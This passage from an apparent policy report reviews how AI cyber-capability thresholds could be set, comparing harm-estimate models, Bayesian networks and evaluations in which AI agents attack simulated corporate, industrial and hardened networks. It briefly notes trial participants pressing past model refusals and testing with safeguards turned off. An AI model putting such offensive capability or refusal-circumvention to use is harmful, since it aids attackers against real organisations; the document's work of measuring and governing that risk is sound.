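They dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. This kept the work manageable, but it left out the corner of the matrix where weak attackers face strong defenses, which is where estimates would be most useful for setting a threshold. The selection also makes one of the main results less surprising, that expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI of October 2025.

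For each scenario, they first estimated the harm without AI, mostly from incident data covering the previous two or three years, and then the harm with AI at two levels of capability. The lower level was the best AI available at the time, which solved 55% of the tasks tested from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real flaws that earned their finders a reward. The higher level was an AI that could do even the hardest tasks they selected from both. That level is no longer very hypothetical for Cybench, which Anterola and colleagues rejected as a measure in July 2026 because models already scored about 93%.

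Besides efficacy uplift and target uplift, Murray and colleagues measure volume uplift, which is the number of attacks per year with AI divided by the number without it. They calculate efficacy uplift as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, but they have no formula for target uplift.

The OC2 data-theft scenario shows why success rates alone can't set a threshold. With the AI of 2025, expected harm rose even though the estimated chance of success didn't improve, because the number of attacks had one of the two largest increases of any scenario. A developer with only a matrix of success rates would have seen no change in that cell.

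No single quantity explained the increase in harm across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the estimates assumed that more attacks would attract more police attention.

### Human and simulated experts

The study's nine human experts, out of 43 invited, worked on a single scenario, ransomware against smaller firms. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. With ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round.

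The experts' discussion between rounds showed that an AI's hacking skill is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Some said the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, one of the best-known gangs, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, but victims may be less willing to pay a group they have never heard of.

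For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies these quantities, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less harm from a more capable AI, even though they were told it could do everything the weaker one could.

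Expected harm fell in two scenarios, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall probably comes from the way they expressed uncertainty. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. For quantities, the study used this average:

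average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline loss is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.5 million to $20 million. The average is about $4.1 million. If a simulated expert then raises the most likely loss to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million, the model's average falls by 70%, to about $1.2 million, even though the expert expects a larger typical loss.

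The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and these problems support that advice. The human estimates for smaller firms deserve more weight than the rest, though they come from only nine people.

### Do attackers move up to harder targets?

Two pairs of scenarios change the victim but keep the attacker class and general method the same. They were meant to detect target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims.

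In the ransomware pair, the smaller firms had 75 to 250 employees, and the large ones had up to a few thousand. With AI, more gangs attacked smaller firms, and successful attacks on them rose sharply. The number of gangs attacking large firms barely changed, and successful attacks on those firms rose only modestly. Murray and colleagues found no clear sign of target uplift.

The infrastructure pair compared a utility with about 500,000 customers to one with seven to nine million. As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large utilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones, especially at the higher AI level. But successful attacks increased less against large utilities than against small ones.

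Both comparisons use a target's size as a stand-in for how hard it is to attack. The researchers put the smaller utility at about RAND's SL3 or just below, and the larger one between the upper part of SL3 and the lower part of SL4. The larger utility is therefore at most about one level more secure, but it has more than ten times as many customers, so we can't tell which difference produced a given result. A cleaner comparison would estimate the same attack on one utility twice, once with SL3 controls and once with SL4 controls.

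Counting attackers is also a poor way to detect a new ability, because attackers choose the targets that pay best. The gangs in the study seek an average ransom of about $100,000 from a smaller firm and $1 million from a large one. Suppose, with invented success rates, that a gang has a 20% chance against a smaller firm and a 1% chance against a large one. An attempt is then worth an average of $20,000 against the smaller firm and $10,000 against the large one. If a model raises the chances to 40% and 3%, the values become $40,000 and $30,000. The gang still prefers smaller firms, so the number of gangs attacking large firms might not change, whereas a matrix would show that their chance of success against large firms had tripled.

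The study also has difficulty with pairs of attacker and target that don't yet occur. Its example is amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Without AI, the number of such attackers is zero, so there is nothing to multiply, and somebody has to guess how many would appear. Target uplift would be most alarming in these cases.

The study also doesn't model how defenders would respond. The researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is reasonable for a short forecast. But large firms can probably afford new defenses sooner than small ones, so leaving out the response may exaggerate future success, especially against large firms. The ransomware result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't provide target uplift, because the large-firm estimates came entirely from simulated experts and the measures could miss the effect even if it were there.

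### Attacker tiers for ordinary victims

Anterola and colleagues use five attacker tiers adapted from RAND's OC classes, from AT1, which consists of large numbers of low-skilled attackers, to AT5, which consists of states. RAND's classes describe the theft of model weights, so the researchers adjusted the resources, skills and methods to fit attacks on ordinary victims. They warn readers not to treat an AT tier as the OC class with the same number, but one of their estimates for AT3 takes its stage-by-stage probabilities from SaferAI's scenario of OC3 ransomware against smaller firms.

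They then divided the world's cybercrime among ten kinds of attack. The "harm AI adds" column is for public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The final column, calculated from their figures, shows the added yearly harm if the success rate rises by one percentage point and the number of attempts stays the same.

| Tier | Attack | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Loss per success | Harm AI adds | One extra point |
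|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing for login details | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion | $8 billion |
| AT1 | Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion | $4 billion |
| AT2 | Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $15 billion | $5 billion |
| AT2 | Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $8.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| AT3 | Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $12 billion | $2 billion |
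| AT3 | Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| AT4 | Zero-day attacks on hardened organizations | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $0.06 billion | $1.3 billion |
| AT4 | Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $0.18 billion | $3.5 billion |
| AT5 | Disrupting critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion | $1.8 billion |
| AT5 | Compromise on a national scale | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | Under $0.01 billion | $1.2 billion |

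In total, AI adds $67.9 billion a year in expected harm, and about 73% of that comes from AT1 and AT2. Attacks on hardened organizations contribute less than 0.1%. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that AI developers worry about the wrong targets.

But the small figure for hardened organizations depends on an assumption. Anterola and colleagues assumed that a model like Mythos Preview wouldn't help much with state-level operations, so they gave the extra attacks on hardened organizations a 1% chance of success. If those attacks succeeded as often as existing ones, at 20%, they would add $1.25 billion instead of $0.06 billion, which is 20 times as much but still a small part of the total.

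The baseline is uncertain too. The researchers chose figures for the ten rows that add up to $500 billion, to match an outside estimate of global cybercrime damage whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, though most victims probably never report. The researchers acknowledge that the dominance of AT1 and AT2 is a modeling choice.

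The total also counts only the harm from extra attacks that AI brings about, not any help AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. If existing AT1 to AT3 attackers also reached the success rates assumed for the extra attacks, they would cause about $96.5 billion more harm, bringing the total to about $164 billion. A matrix measures this help to existing attackers, since it compares the same attackers with and without the model.

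The estimate also omits the ways AI helps defenders, who already use it to filter phishing and detect malware. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra AT1 and AT2 harm, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

### The 1.5% estimate

A developer can reduce the harm from a dangerous model by limiting who uses it. Anterola and colleagues describe this with an exposure figure, which is the AI-enabled harm under a given kind of release compared with the harm under public access. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, exposure must fall to:

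$1 billion / $67.9 billion = about 1.5% of public access

The $1 billion figure comes from California's Senate Bill 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Here it serves as a limit on a whole year's damage from many incidents, most of them small. The researchers say they use it only as a rough reference point.

They calculate exposure by multiplying the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability those attackers can use, how fast they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them. They then add leakage, such as stolen weights. In an invented case, 10% of attackers get access, safeguards leave them 80% of the ability at half the speed, and monitoring misses half of them. Exposure is then 2% before any leakage, which is already over the 1.5% limit, so meeting that limit requires strict controls.

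No one knows whether any real system meets the target. The researchers assume that a program restricted to trusted customers would cut exposure to 0.1% for AT1 but only to 9% for AT5, because a state can set up a convincing front company. The added harm would then be $0.32 billion, which is below the limit. A public service with safety filters would allow $39.3 billion. These exposure figures are the researchers' initial guesses. If the exposure of AT1 and AT2 attackers under the trusted program were ten times what they assume, the harm would be about $1.6 billion, and the program would miss the target.

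The target also depends on the baseline, ranging from about 7% to 0.7% across the cybercrime estimate's interval. The firmest conclusion is that the expected harm from unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds even with the lowest baseline. The researchers describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and it shouldn't be treated as more than that.

### A ladder of tests

Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, Anterola and colleagues don't base their proposed threshold on them. They instead propose a ladder of capabilities, with more than one point at which a developer must act. It begins with multi-step attacks, moves on to finding vulnerabilities without help, and ends with breaking into hardened targets fully autonomously.

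The lowest rung is completing AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Even on this rung, a model must carry out the whole attack itself, so the bottom and top of the ladder differ mainly in how hard the target is. The ladder therefore covers one row of an attacker-by-hardness matrix, the row for a model acting alone, and leaves out how much the model helps a novice or a crime syndicate.

For the middle rung, the researchers suggest a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. They say TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source projects, has passed this rung for open-source software. They suggest no separate test with hardened targets for the top rung, where a definition of "hardened" is most needed.

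A single success triggers the lowest rung, despite its confidence-interval requirement, because the lower end of the exact 95% interval is then above zero. That lower end is about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts and about 0.025% for one in 100.

Repeated failure is just as easy to misread. If a model fails all ten attempts, the exact interval for its true success rate runs from zero to about 31%. Anterola and colleagues list several models with no successes in ten attempts as having a rate below 5%, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. A model could fail to reach the lowest rung and still be able to complete the attack fairly often.

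### A network of probabilities instead of a line

Jackson and colleagues, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, object to any rule that treats a model as dangerous just above a line and safe just below it. They also criticize undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few developers have been more specific. Magic's threshold, for example, includes the case where a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic specifies an attacker, a budget and a kind of target, but "substantial" could still mean 10% or 60%.

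They propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected variables that updates its probabilities as evidence comes in. Each variable, or node, has several possible states, such as low, medium and high. Arrows show which nodes influence others, and a table for each node gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that feed into it. The final node could have the states "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable".

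A small invented network shows how the updating works. Suppose researchers think there is a 30% chance that a model is capable of attacking hardened networks. If it is, an attack with its help succeeds 20% of the time, and if it isn't, 1% of the time. Before any test, the overall chance of success is:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%

The researchers then run a test that a capable model passes 80% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%, and the estimated chance of a successful attack rises to about 16%. If it fails, the estimated chance of a successful attack falls to about 2.7%.

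A network can also include what defenders do. In a phishing example, Jackson and colleagues use nodes for how well AI writes and how well email filters work to estimate whether an employee opens a malicious message. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated AI messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. In the same study, an AI model detected about 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a filter that good screened every message, fewer than 2% of the AI messages would lead to a click. Real filters may do worse, and how well they work is the most important uncertainty, which the 54% figure leaves out.

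Researchers could also run the network backward, starting from an intolerable outcome to find its most likely causes. SaferAI's study also uses Bayesian networks, but Murray and colleagues simplified theirs so much that the networks can't answer every question of this kind, though they can still be used to estimate the overall chance of success.

The main practical problem is the number of estimates required. If a node has four states and depends on three others with four states each, its table needs 64 rows and 192 separate numbers. That one node therefore needs more than five times as many numbers as there are cells in a 35-cell matrix for one AI model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. Somebody also has to keep both the network's structure and its numbers up to date.

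A finished network is hard to check because there is no record of "intolerable" cyber risks to compare it with. One suggested check is to give the network only what was known before a real AI-enabled campaign and see whether it predicts the campaign. This test would be useful, but there have been so few campaigns that a network could pass by luck.

A network doesn't remove the need for a threshold either. If it gives a 40% chance that the risk is intolerable, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. Jackson and colleagues recognize that society has to decide what is intolerable, and that somebody must specify which results lead to which actions. Their proposal is best understood as a way to combine evidence before applying a threshold.

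### Choosing between a test and a total

A matrix is much easier to audit than an estimate of harm. An independent tester can rebuild the network, give the model the same budget and count its successes. If the developer and the tester disagree, they can run more attempts, but that won't settle whether a break-in costs $4 million or $8 million, or how many criminals will use a model that doesn't exist yet.

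Exposure is even harder to check. An auditor would need the developer's records of how often false customers pass identity checks, attackers get around monitoring, and criminals take over legitimate accounts. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing body can demand this information to enforce a threshold shared by all companies. Senate Bill 53 penalizes a developer only for breaking its own published framework.

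Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but a total can hide the change in capability that a threshold is supposed to detect. In the calculations by Anterola and colleagues, a model that completes AISI's simulated attack 60% of the time adds $67.9 billion of harm a year. A model that never completes it still adds $49.9 billion, because they assume it helps just as much with AT1 and AT2 attacks. Going from never to 60% is a major advance in capability, but it raises the total by only 36%. Both totals are far above the $1 billion limit, so the limit doesn't distinguish the two models.

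Developers could combine the two methods by using harm estimates to choose the limits and tests to decide whether a model had exceeded them. The final column of the table of attacks gives rough weights. One extra percentage point of success adds between $1 billion and $8 billion in harm a year, depending on the attack. The range isn't wider because the rarer attacks cost far more each. If the figures were right, using the same percentage limit for every cell would be crude but not absurd.

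A ten-point limit on the increase against hardened organizations would permit about $12.5 billion of added harm a year under public access, before counting any extra attempts. Holding the added harm to $1 billion a year would require a limit of 0.8 points, which is too small to measure in practice because testers would need about 40,000 attacks with the model and another 40,000 without it to reliably detect a rise from 20% to 20.8%.

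Restricting access is a more practical way to reduce the harm. With the 4.5% exposure that Anterola and colleagues assume for AT4 attackers under a trusted-customer program, the same ten-point increase would add about $0.56 billion. A developer could therefore set a measurable limit and restrict access to any model that exceeds it, provided an auditor can confirm that the restrictions work as well as the developer assumes.

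## What tests show about attackers, targets and AI

A developer can set a limit for the cells of a matrix only if someone can measure those cells. Most published tests of AI hacking vary either the attacker or the target but not both, so each test covers only part of one row or column.

### Novices with a chatbot

The most careful test of the attacker axis is a randomized trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Its 157 participants included novices and people with a technical background. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

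AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point rise would matter a great deal, but the trial was too small to show whether it was real. If about half the participants were novices, each group had roughly 39 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The true effect could be anything from nothing to almost 40 points. To reliably detect a rise from, say, 30% to 48%, the trial would have needed about 110 novices in each group. Results on the harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because nearly everyone failed them.

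AI helped novices mostly on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and a reason to keep going. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither speedup was statistically significant.

The models' safeguards were on during the trial. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with the public versions of these models. The uplift would probably have been greater with the safeguards off.

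In a hacking contest, by contrast, experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes the three-day event, which had 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty and in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. The teams presumably chose whether to use AI, so the ones that did may have differed in other ways. RAND's randomized study is better designed, but the advantage it found for novices is statistically weak, and who gains most is still an open question.

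### The same challenges with an agent

RAND soon reused its own challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). This time the researchers gave them to Claude Code, a tool that lets an AI model run commands on a computer instead of just advising the user. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

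These models were available by April 2026, so the trial's results for novices with AI were already out of date when RAND published them in late May.

No novices took part in the follow-up, despite its title. It measured something very close to a model acting alone, which sets a minimum for what a novice could achieve by handing over all the work. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would still find installing the tool daunting, though they expect that barrier to fall quickly. The inference about novices is reasonable, and a test with a few dozen of them could confirm it in a day.

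It's also unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from running them as agents. The trial used 2025 models as chatbots, and the follow-up used 2026 models as agents. Testing the 2025 models as agents too would have separated the two effects.

In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same system, so its target was easier than the one the human participants had faced. This probably didn't change the overall result, since the agents solved everything, but it shows why testers should reset the target after every attempt.

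### A weakly defended network

RAND's challenges were passive, vulnerable systems. UK AISI has gone further along the hardness axis by having models alone attack whole simulated networks. In one of these tests, The Last Ones, a model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database on a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can also score attacks that stop partway. UK AISI estimates that the whole attack would take humans about 20 hours.

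| Model | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |

The result for the later Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts, while Anterola and colleagues say two. With so few attempts, the difference hardly matters. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. Even the apparent improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck.

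Opus 4.6's results allow a rough comparison of two of these targets. It was one of the models that solved RAND's challenges in under an hour each, but it never completed The Last Ones. The two tests used different software around the model, but The Last Ones is very likely the harder target. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a "small, weakly defended company network". RAND's harder challenges, which almost none of the human participants solved, would therefore belong among the softer targets in a matrix.

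Where a model gets stuck also affects what can be learned from its failure. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not reveal what it could do to the industrial part. The later version completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

### Zero Energy

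AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with much better security that simulates the IT systems of a made-up company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and that the work took five months.

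AISI had deliberately left a weak route through its earlier ranges for models to find. It left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way through that the designers didn't know about. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
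| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and hadn't seen it in its ranges before.

The conditions favored the attacker in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account:

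- AISI turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies when it releases the models.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched for attacks or responded to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began with a foothold inside the network.

Other conditions were less clearly favorable. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

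The setup error is probably the most important of these for a matrix, because getting in can be the hardest part of an attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested 18 models against one company-style network, both with and without an employee's login. Four models gained full control of the network in at least some runs, but only Claude Mythos did so from outside without a login. The same model could therefore look much more dangerous if tested only with a login than if tested only without one. Zero Energy falls in between, because the Astra models had a foothold but no login. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

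The results are still a big step up from The Last Ones. A foothold doesn't account for them, because real attackers often get one by deceiving an employee, and Sol failed every attempt. Thesis9 notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Even so, the Astra models' success shows that keeping planted weaknesses out of a network and following many standard good practices isn't enough to stop a model that starts inside, at least when nobody is watching.

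It is much less clear how hard Zero Energy would be for people. Thesis9 points out that some news coverage, in comparing the model's five hours with AISI's five months, compared the time taken to break into a network with the time taken to build one. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Having a few professional teams attack Zero Energy without AI would help to measure the difference.

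Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, because both succeeded in every run. Their results, 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11, are consistent with true success rates as low as 74% and 72%. But the older model took almost three times as long and cost about two and a half times as much. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, argues that the next tests should measure how much effort an attack takes. Measuring effort would keep a range useful for a while after models start to beat it every time.

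### Two reports on the same model

GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. AISI considers this evidence that the model can attack a hardened target, as OpenAI's Critical classification implies. This seems to conflict with Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports that the model had no success against "fully hardened targets".

The targets were very different. Zero Energy is a whole network, the work of one team over five months, and a weakness in any of its many systems might give the attacker a way forward. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses current, off-the-shelf products, such as databases and mobile phones, and gives the model a fixed goal. For example, a model might have to break into an up-to-date phone just by sending it a text message. Leading phone makers have spent years removing weaknesses, and many outside researchers look for more. A network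 can be much better defended than most companies' networks and still be easier to break into than such a phone.

Both reports can therefore be right. AISI's "hardened" seems to mean a network that follows good security practice, while Irregular's "fully hardened" is probably closer to the strongest protection available. Without a shared scale, readers can't tell how far apart those levels of protection are.

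The difference between two targets can be a single setting. Irregular found that Astra could run its own code inside a common browser, but the test configuration had the browser's content sandbox turned off. The sandbox limits what an attacker can do after breaking into part of the browser, so an attack on an ordinary browser would also have to escape it. OpenAI reported that Astra broke out of a browser's stable release completely. Recording both results as "browser compromised" would combine two quite different targets.

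Irregular's negative finding also rests on only seven challenges in FrontierCyber's hardest band. If Astra could solve a third of all such challenges, it would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Failing all seven suggests that these targets are much harder for Astra than Zero Energy was, but it's weak evidence that they are beyond its abilities.

### How Irregular grades difficulty

Irregular's grading systems could be a starting point for putting AISI's network and Irregular's phones on one scale. Each challenge in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* has an environment (the system under attack), an objective (what counts as success) and a configuration (the attacker's starting access, tools, information and budget). AISI might have caught its setup error in Zero Energy if it had recorded the attacker's starting access this way and checked it before each run.

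Nobody knows in advance how to solve a FrontierCyber challenge, because Irregular doesn't plant flaws in the software. Before any model tries a challenge, Irregular predicts its difficulty from features such as the programming language, how closely researchers have examined the software, how much access the attacker starts with, and how many flaws an attack would probably have to combine. It then places the challenge in one of four bands, from Easy to Elite. After the runs, experts and automated checks compare the predictions with what the models did, including partial progress.

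The predictions didn't sort the challenges very well for either OpenAI model:

| Predicted difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance may explain some of this. What makes a target hard for people may also differ from what makes it hard for a model. Either way, if these bands were the columns of a matrix, the success rate would rise as targets supposedly got harder, a sign that some targets are in the wrong column.

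Difficulty changes as flaws become public and makers patch them, so each evaluation uses a snapshot that records the exact challenges, software versions and scoring rules. Irregular says that even with the same snapshot, a run in June isn't comparable with one in September, because some of the flaws may have become public in between. Testers filling in a matrix should therefore run the attackers they want to compare at about the same time.

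SOLVE+, which Irregular uses for whole attacks, divides its skills into 21 narrower ones and describes what each score means. For one part of information gathering, a 1 means a single query against a known target, while a 10 means a "hardened target with active counter-reconnaissance measures", or one defended against attempts to study it. This covers only a small part of an attack, but it ties "hardened" to a number and a description.

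The scores for individual skills, c, combine into a score for each step of an attack:

step score = ln(sum of e^c − (n − 1))

The number of skills is n, and subtracting n − 1 stops skills that score zero from adding anything. The same formula then combines the steps, and one-fifth of the planning score is added to the result. In the APT29 example, planning scored 4.2, so it contributed about 0.8 of the total of 5.4.

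This method may give too little weight to defenders. Suppose each step of a ten-step attack scores 3.0 when nobody is watching, for a total of about 5.3 before planning is counted. If a security team made staying hidden as hard as the technical work, each step would score 3.7 and the total would be 5.9, still within the range of an experienced researcher. But if the team had a 20% chance of catching and removing the attacker at each step, only about 11% of attacks would get through all ten. Difficulty and probability are different measures, but a defense that raises the score only modestly could still greatly reduce the attacker's chance of success.

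Staying hidden is also where Astra improved least. On Irregular's smaller, self-contained tasks, Sol's average success rate was 94% at simulated network attacks and 85% at finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra's was 100% at both. At evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Nobody watches for intruders on the Zero Energy range, which leaves out much of the work Astra is worst at, so Astra's results there may overstate how well it would do against a company with an alert security team.

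### Attackers, targets and defenders together

One study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), did vary both attackers and targets. It used AI agents to imitate five well-known groups of state hackers from Russia, China and North Korea. Each attacked a company network and a military network, which other AI agents defended. The defenders had 30 minutes to prepare, and each session lasted about six hours in all.

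The attackers compromised the company network in all ten runs. In all ten runs against the military network, the defenders stopped the attackers or the session ended in a stalemate. It made no difference which group the attackers were imitating.

These results look like strong evidence that targets matter, but they provide very little evidence about the attacker axis, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, played all five groups. Its instructions gave it each group's usual methods and aims, but not that group's money, staff or patience. In RAND's terms, the study therefore tested only one attacker.

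It is also unclear how much the defenders affected the result. In earlier tests without defenders, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take over a company network and about 48 hours for a military one. The attackers in the new study had five and a half hours, so they might have failed against the military network even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. That may be true, but a few undefended runs of the same length would have shown whether the defenders stopped them.

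The tests so far cover the two axes like this:

| Test | Attackers | Targets | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices and technical users, with and without AI | Three attack chains | None |
| Sperisen and colleagues | AI agents with minimal human help | The same challenges | None |
| The hacking contest in SecurityBrief | Teams of varying skill, with and without AI | 36 puzzles at four levels | None |
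| The Last Ones | Models alone | One weakly defended network | None |
| Zero Energy | Models alone | One better-defended network | Automated controls only |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Models alone | 226 challenges in four bands | Products' built-in protections |
| Balassone and colleagues | One model imitating five groups | Two networks | AI agents |

The contest comes closest to a full matrix, since it varied both the people and the difficulty of the puzzles. But a hard puzzle isn't the same as a well-defended network, and teams that choose their own tools make a poor control group. None of these tests had people of different skill levels, with and without AI, attack networks with different levels of protection. Nor did any of them cover the case that worries many developers most, novices using the latest models to attack well-defended networks.

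### A two-axis experiment

Filling those cells would take three versions of one company's network, with soft, medium and hard defenses. These defenses could be based on RAND's lists of controls for its first three security levels. Human analysts would defend all three networks. The attackers would be novices, professionals and a model acting alone. Half of the novices and half of the professionals, chosen at random, would be able to use the model.

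The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the testers want to detect. With 50 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 20%, the effect of the invented model A on novices attacking medium targets, and would be almost certain to detect a rise from 20% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 2% would take more than 400 people in each group, so an experiment with groups of 50 would probably miss small changes against the hardest network.

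The attempts also need to be long enough. IARPA (2025), a research agency for US intelligence, gave 20 professional attackers two eight-hour days each on a simulated company network, and took about eight weeks to get through them all. Sixteen hours would be too short here, since even The Last Ones would take a person about 20. A working week of 40 hours per network is more realistic. If everyone attacks all three networks in random order, the workload looks like this:

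| Group | Size | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 50 people | 150 | 150 weeks |
| Novices with AI | 50 people | 150 | 150 weeks |
| Professionals without AI | 50 people | 150 | 150 weeks |
| Professionals with AI | 50 people | 150 | 150 weeks |
| Model alone | – | 150 | Up to 150 weeks |

With 25 copies of the networks running at once, the 750 attempts would take about 30 weeks. The professionals would spend 300 working weeks attacking, compared with eight in IARPA's experiment. Ten analysts, each pair watching five copies, would add 300 weeks. At an assumed $5,000 a week, the professionals and analysts together would cost $3 million. The model's attempts would cost about $25,000 in computing if each cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

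If each network took five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and three teams worked in parallel, the whole experiment would last about a year.

A few rules would make the results easier to interpret. The analysts shouldn't know which attackers have AI, and should face the same number of other alerts in every attempt. The three networks should contain different flaws, so that nobody can reuse what they learned on an earlier one. Every attacker should start outside the network. The testers could give a foothold to anyone still outside after two days, and would report the results before and after that point separately. This would avoid the confusion over Zero Energy's starting access without doubling the number of participants.

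The experiment also needs a rule for whether the model's safeguards are on or off. Testing with them on measures what the public could do with a released model, while testing with them off measures what someone could do with stolen weights or after getting around the refusals. Most AI capability thresholds concern the model's underlying ability, so testing with safeguards off is the better choice if the testers can run only one version.

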